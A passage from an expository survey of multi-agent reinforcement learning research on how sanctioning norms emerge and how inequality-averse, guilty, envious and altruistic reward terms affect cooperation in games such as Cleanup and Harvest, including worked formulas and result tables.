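Adding the pointless rule to the useful one improved the results further for a while. Early in training, groups with both rules ate more forbidden berries and punished more, as expected with twice as many forbidden colours. But their offences then fell faster and ended up lower, even counting both colours. They also spent less time poisoned. They earned more in total than groups with only the useful rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth tenths of training, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for testing ten periods.

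The advantage in earnings later disappeared. Köster and colleagues suggest this may be because enforcing the pointless rule kept lowering the group's earnings, since each punishment for eating a harmless berry removes 20 points from the group and protects nobody from poison.

### Why does a pointless rule help?

Köster and colleagues attribute the result to a difference between enforcing a rule and obeying one. Agents chase and hit a marked agent in the same way whatever it has eaten, so practice at enforcing one rule carries over to the other. Obeying a rule requires recognizing a particular berry, which an agent must learn separately for each colour. A second rule therefore gives agents more practice at enforcement, and better enforcement makes both rules easier to learn. The payoffs probably help too, because when more agents are marked, a beginner's hits are more likely to land on one,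 so the beginner has less reason to stop using the beam.

To test what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues switched off each agent's learning and placed it in a room with only one berry or one marked agent. Agents from groups with both rules punished the marked agent more readily and were slower to approach the poisonous berry. The improvement was therefore in the agents' own policies and did not depend on the rest of the group being present.

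Among the 15 groups with only the useful rule, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 groups with both rules, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be due to chance. The comparison between the two sets of groups is stronger evidence, because Köster and colleagues decided which groups had the extra rule.

They also varied the number of agents, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The pointless rule tended to help more when each of these was greater, although its benefit did not rise steadily with any of them. They had predicted that a rulebook would help more when the poison is harder to discover alone. But if more colours make each colour rarer, a single rule also gives agents fewer offences to practise punishing, so the colour result fits the practice explanation too.

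A pointless rule may also make a group's norms more legible, so that members can more easily tell what the group punishes and how reliably. Köster and colleagues took this idea from a 2019 simulation by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, in which agents decided whether to stay in a group without knowing how well it enforced its important rules. Pointless rules that took little effort to follow gave them more chances to find out, and groups with such rules retained more of their members after a shock to confidence. The berry agents benefit from practice rather than from this kind of information.

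The berry game is not a social dilemma, because nobody is free-riding. Food is plentiful enough that agents do not compete for it, and an agent that eats the poisonous berry mainly harms itself. The environment's rules also define what counts as an offence and reward agents for punishing it. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a law speaker declared what was unlawful and private citizens enforced it. They acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishing and have not shown that punishment would arise without it. Dasgupta and Musolesi's work with two reward schemes suggests that it would not, at least for simple learners.

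### Learning from everyone's punishments

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the ready-made rule and used social dilemma games. Their agents cannot see one another's rewards or policies, but each can see a record of every punishment in the group. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to drivers who honk at bad driving, where every honk goes into a database that all cars can read.

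The record covers occasions when an agent was close enough to zap another with its beam. For each one, it includes what the agent saw just beforehand and whether the agent zapped the other. Each agent uses the record to train a second neural network, a classifier, which estimates the probability *p* that the group would punish in a given scene. Training reduces the classifier's average error, which is −log *p* for a scene that led to punishment and −log(1 − *p*) for a scene that did not.

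The agent then receives a bonus for zapping when its classifier puts *p* at one-half or more, and a penalty, usually twice as large as the bonus, for zapping when *p* is lower. If it does not zap, it receives neither. These are intrinsic rewards, so Vinitsky and colleagues built in the motive to punish the same targets as the group but did not specify who those targets should be.

Agents that start out acting almost at random can end up agreeing because the classifier magnifies small differences in how often they punish each behaviour. Punishments are rare, so the program averages the errors for punished and unpunished scenes separately and gives the two averages equal weight. A well-trained classifier therefore puts *p* above one-half for any behaviour that agents punish more often than average, even if they seldom punish it.

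Suppose agents zap idle neighbours 4 per cent of the time and working neighbours 2 per cent of the time, perhaps because idle ones tend to be near the food. The classifiers learn to label idleness as punishable, and every agent then gets a bonus for zapping idlers and a penalty for zapping workers. The gap between the two rates widens, which gives the classifiers a clearer pattern to learn. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

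They tested it in two games that combine free riding with a problem of coordination:

- **Allelopathic Harvest.** Sixteen agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in another colour. The larger a colour's share of the patches, the faster its berries grow, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Everyone would rather eat than plant.
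- **Clean Up with Startup Problem.** This variant of Cleanup has two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, and do not grow at all if the agents clean both equally. The agents must therefore settle on which kind to clean and find enough agents to do it.

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest planting or cleaning and turns grey after eating, immediately or with some probability, so others can usually recognize a free rider. A first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second zap, if it comes soon enough, takes 10 points from the agent and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. As in Perolat's game, zapping a rival also leaves more food for the shooter.

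Vinitsky and colleagues ran the harvest game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, comparing their agents, which had the classifier, with ordinary independent learners. With the classifier, the most common berry colour came to cover more than half of the patches on average, and groups in the cleaning game focused more on one kind of pollution. Total reward rose in both games, even after subtracting losses from punishment and excluding intrinsic rewards.

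The number of zaps stayed about the same in the harvest game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from how the agents used them. In the harvest game, the group's punishments gave agents more reason to plant the leading colour rather than another colour or none.

### A norm that nobody prefers

Some groups in the harvest game settled on planting blue, although every agent preferred either red or green. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish those who don't, their classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved. The classifiers' training includes no information about which colour would bring the most reward.

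A simplified calculation shows how much such a group loses. Suppose a single-colour field yields 1 unit of berries and all agents eat the same amount. If the field is divided equally among red, green and blue, each patch grows at a third of the full rate.

| What the group plants | Berries | Reward to an agent that prefers red | Reward to an agent that prefers green | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
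| Only red | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Only green | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Only blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A third of each | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A group that settles on blue gets a third less than it could, but more than twice what it would get without any agreement. Switching to red would double the reward of half the agents and, once the new field had grown, leave the others no worse off. But an agent that replants a few patches in red on its own barely speeds up their growth and risks being zapped. The group can therefore stay with blue even though switching together would help.

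Blue also produces the most equality of the three single-colour norms. By Hughes and colleagues' measure, equality is 1 in a blue group and about 0.83 in a red or green one. No agent in this game is averse to inequality, and a blue group reaches perfect equality in this calculation only because it has settled on the colour that nobody prefers.

The norm can also break down. Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the cleaning game, total reward rose sharply and then declined. They could not establish why, but they suggest two possible causes. Agents still exploring at random may zap cooperators even after most free riding has stopped, which may teach the classifiers that the group punishes cooperation. Alternatively, the classifiers may forget how the group treats free riders once there are none left to learn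 from. The second possibility resembles the drift that removes unused threats in evolutionary models.

The norm was weaker but still present when each agent learned only from the punishments it had seen itself. These groups did better than ordinary learners but not as well as groups with the shared record. Setting the bonus and penalty at 0.9 each, slightly less than the value of an apple, also reduced total reward a little. An agent could then profit by zapping someone its classifier labeled as approved, if that gained it an apple.

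The blue norm is at least better than no norm, but Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in other games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. Similarly, in Boyd and Richerson's model, punishment can stabilize any rule.

### Norms that divide up the work

When a group needs its members to do different things, punishing everyone who departs from the majority would be a mistake. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, studied norms that depend on a member's role. In their settlement game, each individual on a grid chooses at every step to be a forager, hunter, cleaner or soldier. Hunting earns more than foraging, but only if enough neighbours also hunt. Cleaning and soldiering earn nothing, but if nobody does them, waste and raids can wipe out everyone's income.

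Individuals learn which role brings the most reward through a simple form of Q-learning. After every choice, the group applies a table of sanctions, which sets how much someone in one role must give to or take from a neighbour in another. The sanctions transfer reward without destroying any.

Individuals must apply the table and cannot change it. A search procedure changes the table for the whole group. It starts from a random table, makes a small change, lets the individuals learn their roles again, and keeps the new table if it raises the group's average payoff. A penalty for each rule favours short tables.

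One norm found by the search has only two rules. Hunters take 1.45 points from each neighbour who forages and give 0.60 to each neighbour who cleans. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters can therefore collect 4.8 points per step for work that otherwise earns nothing, while hunting earns at most 6. Where raids were also a threat, another norm had hunters give points to both cleaners and soldiers.

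Without sanctions, everyone in the settlement became a forager. In a second game, about a shared pasture, everyone became a greedy herder and the herders soon exhausted the grass. Groups with sanctions earned more than groups without them, and more than groups whose members learned from their neighbours' payoffs, whether alone or combined with their own. Groups with sanctions also came closest to an upper bound that Yaman and colleagues calculated by assigning the roles directly.

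In two of the five versions of the pasture game, most searches with the penalty on rules failed to find a norm that kept the grass growing. Only 4 of 30 succeeded in one version and 7 of 30 in the other.

Yaman and colleagues assume a further norm that makes everyone sanction as the table requires, so second-order free riding cannot occur. They did not set out to explain why anyone would give up reward to enforce a norm. In their search, they also score each norm by its effect on the whole group, which they interpret as selection between groups.

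Hunters' payments to cleaners survive because they keep cleaners at work. An observer might mistake them for a dislike of inequality, but the search gives no weight to how evenly the payoffs are spread. Although individuals can change roles at every step, they settle into fixed ones, and Yaman and colleagues point out that this is enough for social stratification to emerge.

### What kept these norms stable?

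The three studies differ in where the norm comes from, but none of them requires an agent to punish a wrongdoer at a loss.

| | Köster and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues | Yaman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides whom to punish? | The environment's rule | The group's past punishments | A search for the highest average payoff |
| How can others recognize a violation? | A mark on the offender | The colour of the agent's latest work | The neighbour's role |
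| What does the punisher gain? | Points from the environment | An intrinsic reward | What the target loses |
| Can an agent decline to punish? | Yes | Yes | No |

All three also make violations easy to recognize. In Vinitsky's games, a single image is enough to identify a free rider, and Vinitsky and colleagues note that their classifier can learn only norms with such a visible cue. Real defection is often harder to see. Tang's agents need no colours or marks because they predict which actions would reduce their own reward. When an action harms everyone, they can agree on whom to punish without a norm, but they can't use these predictions to decide which colour to plant or which kind of pollution to clean.

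A stable norm must also survive the arrival of members who don't know it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) conjectures that populations will tend to keep their norms and that newcomers will adopt them, mainly by watching whom others punish. People seem to learn in a similar way. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that rules about how to punish vary substantially between societies, which suggests that people can learn them.

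The most direct recent test for artificial agents gives the second conjecture limited support. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, placed a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café or a clothes shop, with an arbitrary hidden norm about where to walk or how to queue. When anyone broke the norm, a red cross appeared on the offender for one step. The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the norm while pursuing its own task, and then had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

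The best language model, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3 per cent of tests in a familiar layout. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 44 per cent, but in 90.7 per cent when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so it failed mostly because it hadn't worked out the norm. Q-learners with neural networks, trained for a million steps on each norm, succeeded in only 8 to 13 per cent. One type of Q-learner completed every task when it wasn't penalised for violations and collisions, but only about a tenth when it was. The penalties seem to have done more to discourage it from pursuing the task than to teach it the norm.

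The language models learned mainly from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from others' compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a mistaken idea of the norm while other agents contradicted it 173 times without being punished, and gave it up only after its own next violation. Vinitsky's agents, by contrast, did better when they could learn from punishments they had not witnessed.

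How easily a newcomer can learn a norm also depends on how clearly the punishment identifies the offence. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a community of language models refuses to share its reasoning with a newcomer that breaks a hidden writing rule, such as a rule to replace "because" with an invented word. The refusal doesn't show which rule was broken. Newcomers with only a memory of past conversations largely failed to learn the rules. Those with an added component for inferring the rules did better, but they also copied habits that nobody enforced. In a small test that used red crosses as a more explicit punishment, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook an unenforced habit for the norm, although the habit sometimes interfered with its performance.

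Two earlier designs give newcomers more help. In *Normative Modules* (2024), several chieftains each announce which fruit to harvest, but the group punishes according to only one chieftain's announcement. Language-model agents with a component for identifying that chieftain generally followed the norm better than agents without one. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), newcomers initially consider each possible set of rules unlikely, then revise their beliefs as they watch experienced members.

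When a norm stops nearly all violations, the agents in these studies lose much of the experience from which they learn to maintain it, so using compliance as evidence matters most then. Li and colleagues made sure that at least one member of each community broke the norm during the learning period, because if everyone complied, the newcomer would see no punishments except its own. Vinitsky's classifiers may have run into the same difficulty once free riding had stopped, and Köster's agents needed frequent offences to learn enforcement at all.

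## What changes when agents are built to dislike inequality?

In the norm experiments, the designers' rewards or rules gave agents their reasons to punish. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues instead added Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties, one for having less than others and one for having more, to the rewards of agents playing Cleanup and Harvest. These agents weren't directly rewarded for fining anyone, but an agent penalized for having less could reduce that penalty by fining whoever was ahead 50 points.

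Hughes and colleagues call an agent envious if its α is above zero and guilty if its β is.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs at the end of a game. In a grid world, agents collect rewards one apple at a time, and two agents rarely get one at the same moment. If two agents take turns eating, one gets 1 and the other gets 0 at every step, so their rewards are always unequal when compared step by step, even though their totals are equal at the end.

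Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade. Agent *j*'s smoothed reward at step *t* is

eⱼᵗ = γλ · eⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ

where rⱼᵗ is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old rewards fade. Agent *i* then learns from

uᵢᵗ = rᵢᵗ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0)

where N is the number of agents and the sums run over the others. To calculate this, every agent needs to know every other agent's smoothed reward at every step.

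*Fairness over Equality* by Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) sets γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.9, so an apple counts half as much after six steps. The smoothed rewards of the two agents that take turns soon settle at about 4.9 for the one that has just eaten and 4.3 for the other. These values reflect the turn-taking better than the raw rewards of 1 and 0 at each step.

Smoothing also makes the penalties stronger than they look. An agent that is ahead of everyone and eats another apple is penalized for the wider lead immediately, and again at every later step until the apple has faded from its smoothed reward. With the same values of γ and λ, and as long as the agent stays ahead, these penalties have a discounted total of about 8.5β. An apple is still worth 0.58 to the agent when β is 0.05, but when β is above about 0.12, the agent does better not to eat it.

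Both terms can only reduce an agent's reward, as *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. An inequality-averse agent therefore does best when everyone's rewards are equal, and the formula doesn't distinguish between raising low rewards and lowering high ones.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with either guilt or envy and compared them with groups in which each agent was rewarded only for its own apples. These selfish groups did badly in both games.

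| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty agents | Large improvement, but only if enough of the group is guilty | Small improvement when all five are guilty |
| Envious agents | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

In groups of five guilty agents playing Cleanup, two agents came to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the groups did not rely on fines. An agent that is ahead of the others can learn by trial and error that cleaning is the quickest way to reduce its guilt, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others to eat.

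In Harvest, guilt gives a less reliable signal. Whether an agent narrows its lead by sparing an apple depends on where the remaining apples are and who gets to them, which changes from moment to moment. Envy works better because an agent pulls ahead while it strips a patch, and an envious agent fines it immediately. The target can easily connect the fine with what it was doing. A single envious agent was enough to police the other four and keep the apples growing.

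Groups with envious agents ate many more apples than selfish groups, but the fines used for policing destroyed a large part of the gain. Human groups in the laboratory have the same problem, especially in the early rounds.

Envy fails in Cleanup because fines discourage eating without encouraging cleaning. A fined agent could respond in many ways, and few involve going to the river. Envy also makes cleaning less rewarding. If an agent with an α of 5 cleans while each of the other four eats an apple, it loses 5 points of utility at that step as well as missing the apples.

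Hughes and colleagues checked that the envy and guilt penalties produce envious and guilty behaviour. In the two-room game where one agent can press a button to destroy its richer neighbour's apples, envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. In another version, the richer agent could add apples to its neighbour's room at no loss to itself, and in a third it could give away its own. Guilty agents pressed the button in both, significantly more often than selfish agents. The selfish agents behaved as expected of learners with nothing to gain from the buttons. The dislike of inequality in these experiments therefore came from the term in the reward and did not emerge from learning.

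### An early warning

Overharvesting brings apples now and a bare patch perhaps hundreds of steps later, so a learner has trouble connecting the bare patch to its cause. Guilt and envy lower agents' rewards as soon as one agent pulls ahead. Hughes and colleagues call this an early warning system for dilemmas in which defection is rewarded at first and does its damage later.

One experiment tested this idea by delaying the penalties. The agents had the same preferences, but the penalty for guilt or envy arrived some time after the inequality that caused it. The delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest, which suggests that the penalties had helped because they came soon after the inequality.

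A short calculation in the supplement to the paper shows how the penalties change what pays in the short run. Suppose a cooperator earns *c* and a defector earns *d*, with *d* the larger, and a share *p* of a large group cooperates. The average payoff is d − (d − c)p, so a defector is ahead of the average by (d − c)p. A guilty defector then gets

d − β(d − c)p

which is less than *c* when βp is greater than 1. With an effective weight of 2, for example, cooperating pays once more than half the group cooperates.

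This requires a weight above 1, which is more than Fehr and Schmidt consider plausible for people. Smoothing can raise the effective weight above 1 if rewards fade slowly enough. With γ at 0.99, a β of 0.05 has an effective weight of 0.42 when λ is 0.9 and about 2.5 when λ is 1.

Envy works in the opposite direction. A cooperator's payoff is below the average by (d − c)(1 − p). Hughes and colleagues assume that envy and the fines it leads to lower everyone's payoff in proportion to this shortfall, with a larger constant of proportionality for defectors. If the two constants differ by *a*, cooperating gives the higher payoff when *a*(1 − p) is greater than 1. If *a* is 2, this holds when more than half the group defects.

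Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt can sustain cooperation once several agents have started to cooperate, while envy can start cooperation among defectors but weakens as defectors become rarer. They think this is why guilt works in Cleanup, where agents learn some cooperation early on, and envy works in Harvest, where agents first learn to overharvest.

The argument for envy depends on defectors receiving most of the fines. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. The behaviour that keeps an agent out of the punisher's way may happen to be cooperative, and punishers have reason to avoid hitting one another because the target may fire back. Both are plausible in Harvest, but the envy term depends only on who is ahead, so an agent that has found a rich patch and harvested it with restraint is as good a target as one that has stripped a patch bare.

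### When does an envious agent punish?

Fehr and Schmidt's formula makes it possible to work out when punishing pays for an envious agent, even if the target never changes its behaviour. Take a group of *n* in which one defector is ahead and everyone else is level, and suppose each unit spent on punishment takes *k* from the defector. A lone punisher that spends 1 unit loses that unit. It closes its gap with the defector by k − 1, but falls 1 behind each of the other n − 2 members. Its utility changes by

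−1 + α/(n−1) · [(k − 1) − (n − 2)]

as long as the defector stays ahead. This is positive only if

k > (n − 1)(1 + 1/α)

So the impact ratio has to be greater than the number of other members, and greater still if the punisher is only mildly envious.

| Punisher's α | Ratio needed in a group of 4 | Ratio needed in a group of 5 | Ratio needed in a group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 6 | above 8 | above 18 |
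| 5 | above 3.6 | above 4.8 | above 10.8 |
| No limit | above 3 | above 4 | above 9 |

At 3 to 1 in a group of four, the bracket in the formula is zero, so a lone cooperator in the token game never gains by punishing the defector, however envious it is.

The same approach gives the condition for all three cooperators to punish together. Suppose two of them each spend a token and the third considers holding back. It would keep its token but be 1 ahead of each of the other two, which costs it 2β/3 in guilt. The defector would keep 3 more tokens, which widens the third cooperator's gap with it by 2 and costs 2α/3 in envy. Doing its share is better when

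2α/3 + 2β/3 > 1, or α + β > 1.5

which is Fehr and Schmidt's condition for this game.

The three would benefit from punishing together at a much lower level of envy. If each spends a token, each loses 1 and its gap with the defector narrows by 8, so when α exceeds 0.375, all three are better off than if nobody punished. If β is zero and α is between 0.375 and 1.5, all three want the defector fined, but each would rather leave the punishing to the other two. The second-order problem therefore persists unless the agents dislike inequality strongly.

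In Harvest, the beam takes 50 points from its target and 1 from the agent that fires it. If a punisher in a group of five has an α of 5 and a β of zero, each point of the defector's lead lowers the punisher's utility by 5/4, or 1.25. A hit puts the defector far behind, which removes that penalty. But if the other three agents were level with the punisher, firing lowers its utility by 1 + 3 × 1.25 = 4.75, because it loses 1 point and falls 1 behind each of them. Firing therefore raises the punisher's utility overall when the defector's lead exceeds 4.75 / 1.25 = 3.8 points.

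That is a lead of about four apples. With the fading described earlier, an agent can build this lead by eating five apples in five steps while the others eat none. If the other three are well behind the punisher, a lead of one apple is enough. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. Adding that β raises the four-apple threshold only to about 4.2, even though the punishment leaves the punisher more than 40 points ahead of its target.

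The beam's settings therefore account for much of what envy achieved in Harvest. At the 3 to 1 ratio common in human experiments, the same envious agent in the same group would lose 2.25 points of utility for every point it spent on fines. It could gain only if the defectors later held back, and independent learners have great difficulty linking their fines to such a delayed benefit. Hughes and colleagues report results only for the 50 to 1 beam, so their single policing agent doesn't show that envy would solve the second-order problem at 3 to 1.

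The waste comes from the same settings. An envious agent has reason to fire when another agent is four apples ahead, and each hit lowers the group's total by 51 points. A smaller penalty would also deter, but the agents cannot choose its size.

### When everyone is envious

The fines can also set off a chain of firing. Suppose all five agents have an α of 5, and one has just lost 50 points to the beam, leaving it 50 behind each of the others. If it fires at any one of them, even one that did not fire the first shot, it closes most of the gap between them and raises its own utility by 56.5. Its target then has the same reason to fire. A lone envious agent among four selfish ones cannot set off such a chain, because the selfish agents lose no utility from being behind.

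Something like this seems to have happened when Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) retested the same design in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. They trained agents with a newer actor-critic algorithm, tuned the weights of the social terms for each game, and let the agents see the whole map. Groups of five played Cleanup, and groups of seven played a version of Harvest with the same beam. The table gives total reward per episode and the reward of the poorest agent, averaged over eight runs.

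| What the agents' reward includes | Cleanup: group | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: group | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Own reward and inequality aversion | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Own reward and a share of the others' average | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |

The Cleanup results support Hughes and colleagues. In the smaller groups, inequality aversion nearly quadrupled the group's reward and left the poorest agent far better off. Tuning set the envy weight to zero and kept a small guilt weight of 0.03 in groups of three and seven, which fits the earlier finding that guilt is what helps in this game. But the benefit did not extend to groups of seven, where averse groups earned 345 and selfish ones 313, a difference well within the variation between runs.

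In Harvest, the inequality-averse agents either almost stopped eating or fired at one another. The average was −1,935 with a 95 per cent interval of ±4,576, as it would be if seven runs ended near zero and one near −15,500. That one run would have had about 300 hits per episode.

This is a poor result for envy, but it doesn't refute the original one, because the group was larger, the agents saw more, and the weights were different. Demir and colleagues also found that inequality-averse agents did better than selfish learners in a ten-agent version of Harvest, where the beam removes its target for 25 steps but takes no points. Widespread envy and a fine of 50 look more dangerous together than either does alone.

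Equality in Harvest is not evidence that the agents were aiming for it. The selfish agents all grabbed apples early and soon ran out, which left them poor but nearly equal, with an average of 30 and 28 for the poorest. When Mohamed and colleagues changed only the scale of the agents' own rewards, with no information about the others, the poorest agent got 31, more than under any of the social preferences they tried.

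### Guilty agents are easy to exploit

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilt works in Cleanup only if most of the group has it. An agent without guilt can stay in the field and eat the apples that its guilty neighbours have made possible. The neighbours feel no guilt towards it because they earn less than it does, and without envy they have no motive to fine it. Envy would give them a motive, but fines are ineffective in Cleanup and could be ruinous in Harvest.

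The designer therefore has to choose a mixture of agents that suits the game. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) studied mixtures using social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how someone weighs their own outcome against other people's. Agents trained in groups with varied orientations developed policies that performed particularly well and carried over to new situations better than those of agents trained in uniform groups. This suggests that giving every agent the same α and β is a poor default, but it doesn't show which mixture to choose.

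Researchers also set the strength of the preferences by hand. Hughes and colleagues found their best values by trying many combinations, and small changes can have large effects. When Mohamed and colleagues gave the Cleanup agents a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating and collected nothing in any of the tuning runs. Even a β of 0.12 can make an apple not worth eating, according to the smoothing calculation.

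*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) takes the weight on guilt from published measurements of guilt between people. A weight of this size brought agents' choices closer to human ones in a lottery task modelled on an experiment about responsibility. Such data could replace some of the guesswork, but a weight that reproduces human choices in a lottery might not keep a river clean. Hughes and colleagues suggested letting evolution set the reward terms.

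### Judging others without seeing their rewards

Agents in these experiments have direct access to everyone else's rewards. People don't have this access, and machines from different manufacturers wouldn't either. Mohamed and colleagues removed it. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses what it observes of the others to estimate what it would have earned in their place. During training, it still receives the others' observations and actions.

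Mohamed and colleagues combined this with a comparison that also includes an estimate of what each agent can expect to earn from its present position. Smoothed rewards count only what an agent has already earned, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it. A guilty neighbour then needlessly holds back from eating.

With both changes, groups of five in Cleanup earned 1,353, against 964 for averse agents that saw the true rewards, so access to the others' actual rewards was evidently not necessary. The poorest agent earned 252, close to the average of 271, and all five ate and cleaned in roughly equal shares. Most of the improvement came from looking ahead, which doubled the group's reward.

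The method failed when each agent could see only the 15 by 15 squares around it, as in the original games. Inequality-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards and looked ahead collected nothing, while those with the true rewards and no look-ahead collected 573. The estimates of past rewards remained accurate. The failure came from estimating the future rewards of an agent in a distant part of the map, and agents with the true rewards also failed to cooperate when given the same look-ahead.

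In Harvest, when the new agents could see the whole map, they avoided the beam fights, but mainly because tuning had given them a weaker dislike of being behind. This also removed most of the policing that had made a stronger dislike useful. As a group they earned 271, somewhat more than selfish agents, and the poorest got almost nothing.

In another test in Cleanup, two of the five agents got 2 points per apple and the others got 1. Inequality-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards from their own could not detect the difference. All five ate about the same number of apples, so the two favoured agents ended up with about twice the reward. Agents that knew the true rewards did not even this out either, perhaps because tuning had left them with only a weak dislike of being ahead.

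### When agents start out unequal

The formula treats every difference in reward as unfair. That is reasonable if agents have the same opportunities, because whoever is ahead has probably defected. Demir and colleagues studied agents whose opportunities differ.

They illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which one suspect has a previous conviction and always gets five extra years. If he betrays the other suspect, who stays silent, he gets five years and the other gets three. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the betrayer should feel envy and the suspect he betrayed should feel guilt.

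The same thing happened in a ten-agent Harvest where five agents got 0.5 points per apple and the other five got 1.5. With inequality aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind, were heavily penalized for it, and eventually stopped moving, leaving the apples to the high-reward agents. Demir and colleagues also tried a fairness term based on social value orientation, which penalizes an agent when its reward is out of balance with the others' average. With it, low-reward agents fired mostly at high-reward ones, whether or not those agents had overharvested, because removing them narrowed the gap.

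For this reason, Demir and colleagues compare each agent with its own record. They replace an agent's smoothed reward with

(e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

which runs from 0 to 1 for every agent. An agent near the top of its own range is probably exploiting the others, and an agent near the bottom is probably a victim, however many points each of them has. In the prisoners' example, the betrayer now scores 1 and the silent suspect 0.

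In two further changes, agents with more influence over the game got larger fairness penalties, and agents learned how others were doing only from those they could see, who also passed on what they knew about the rest. With all three changes, both types of agent harvested, fired less, and left more apples for later. In a game where agents could collect each other's coins, the new version of inequality aversion led both types to take only their own.

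Rescaling the comparison means a low-reward agent is no longer penalized just because the others earn three times as much per apple. The agents cooperate better because they no longer try to equalize payoffs. This is closer to a dislike of defection than of inequality, and like contribution-based inequity aversion, it depends on something other than agents' total rewards. Rescaling also gives the designer more numbers to choose. In Harvest, Demir and colleagues multiplied the fairness penalties by 4 for the low-reward agents and by 6 for the high-reward ones.

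### Combining fairness with altruism

An altruistic agent gains when others do well, unlike an inequality-averse agent, which gains only when gaps close. In Mohamed and colleagues' results for altruism alone, agents rewarded with a share of the others' average produced the most apples in Cleanup, but the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. In Harvest, one agent collected about 560 of the group's 657 points. An altruistic agent's reward doesn't depend on how evenly the apples are shared, so nothing in it discourages the agent from always working for the others.

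Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which they posted only in July 2026, combined the two preferences in one formula. For two agents it is

u = (w · own^ρ + (1 − w) · other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *w* is the weight an agent puts on itself. When ρ is 1, the utility is simply a weighted average of the two rewards. As ρ falls, inequality counts for more, and as it approaches minus infinity, the utility approaches the smaller of the two rewards.

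In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues set *w* at 0.3 and ρ at 0.2. If both agents earn 10, each has a utility of 10. If one earns 16 and the other 4, the richer agent's utility is 6.3, compared with 7.6 for the plain weighted average. If it earns 20 and the other nothing, its utility is about 0.05. These agents also give the other's reward more weight than their own, so an agent's utility is slightly higher when it earns 4 and the other earns 16 than when both earn 10.

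Wei and colleagues apply the formula to the rewards that follow an action through the rest of the episode, rather than to a fading record of past rewards. This change is meant to correct another weakness Hughes and colleagues had acknowledged, which is that their agents respond to outcomes rather than predictions.

They tested pairs of agents in a harder Cleanup, where the cleaning beam fails half the time, with ten runs for each kind of agent:

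| | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Group's reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Inequality aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

The inequality-averse agents reduced the gap mainly by leaving some apples for the other agent, which did little to make more apples grow. When Wei and colleagues varied altruism and the preference for fairness separately, more altruism led to more cleaning, but very strong altruism made the pair less equal. A stronger preference for fairness barely changed the total amount of cleaning but spread the work and the reward more evenly.

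In Harvest, the combined agents earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequality-averse ones. The selfish pair was again the most equal, with a score of 0.99. This comparison used a single random seed for each method, so it is weaker evidence than the ten Cleanup runs. Pairs are also an unfavourable test for inequality aversion, which Hughes and colleagues had shown to work in groups of five.

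Punishment played little part in these results. At the start of training in Cleanup, all the agents fired at random and drove their rewards below zero, but they quickly learned to leave one another alone. Wei and colleagues list their agents' tendency not to punish free riders as a limitation. Two altruists have little need to punish each other, but a selfish agent could easily exploit one that cares more about its partner's reward than its own. Wei and colleagues did not test that pairing.

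## Does selection favour dislike of inequality when punishment is possible?

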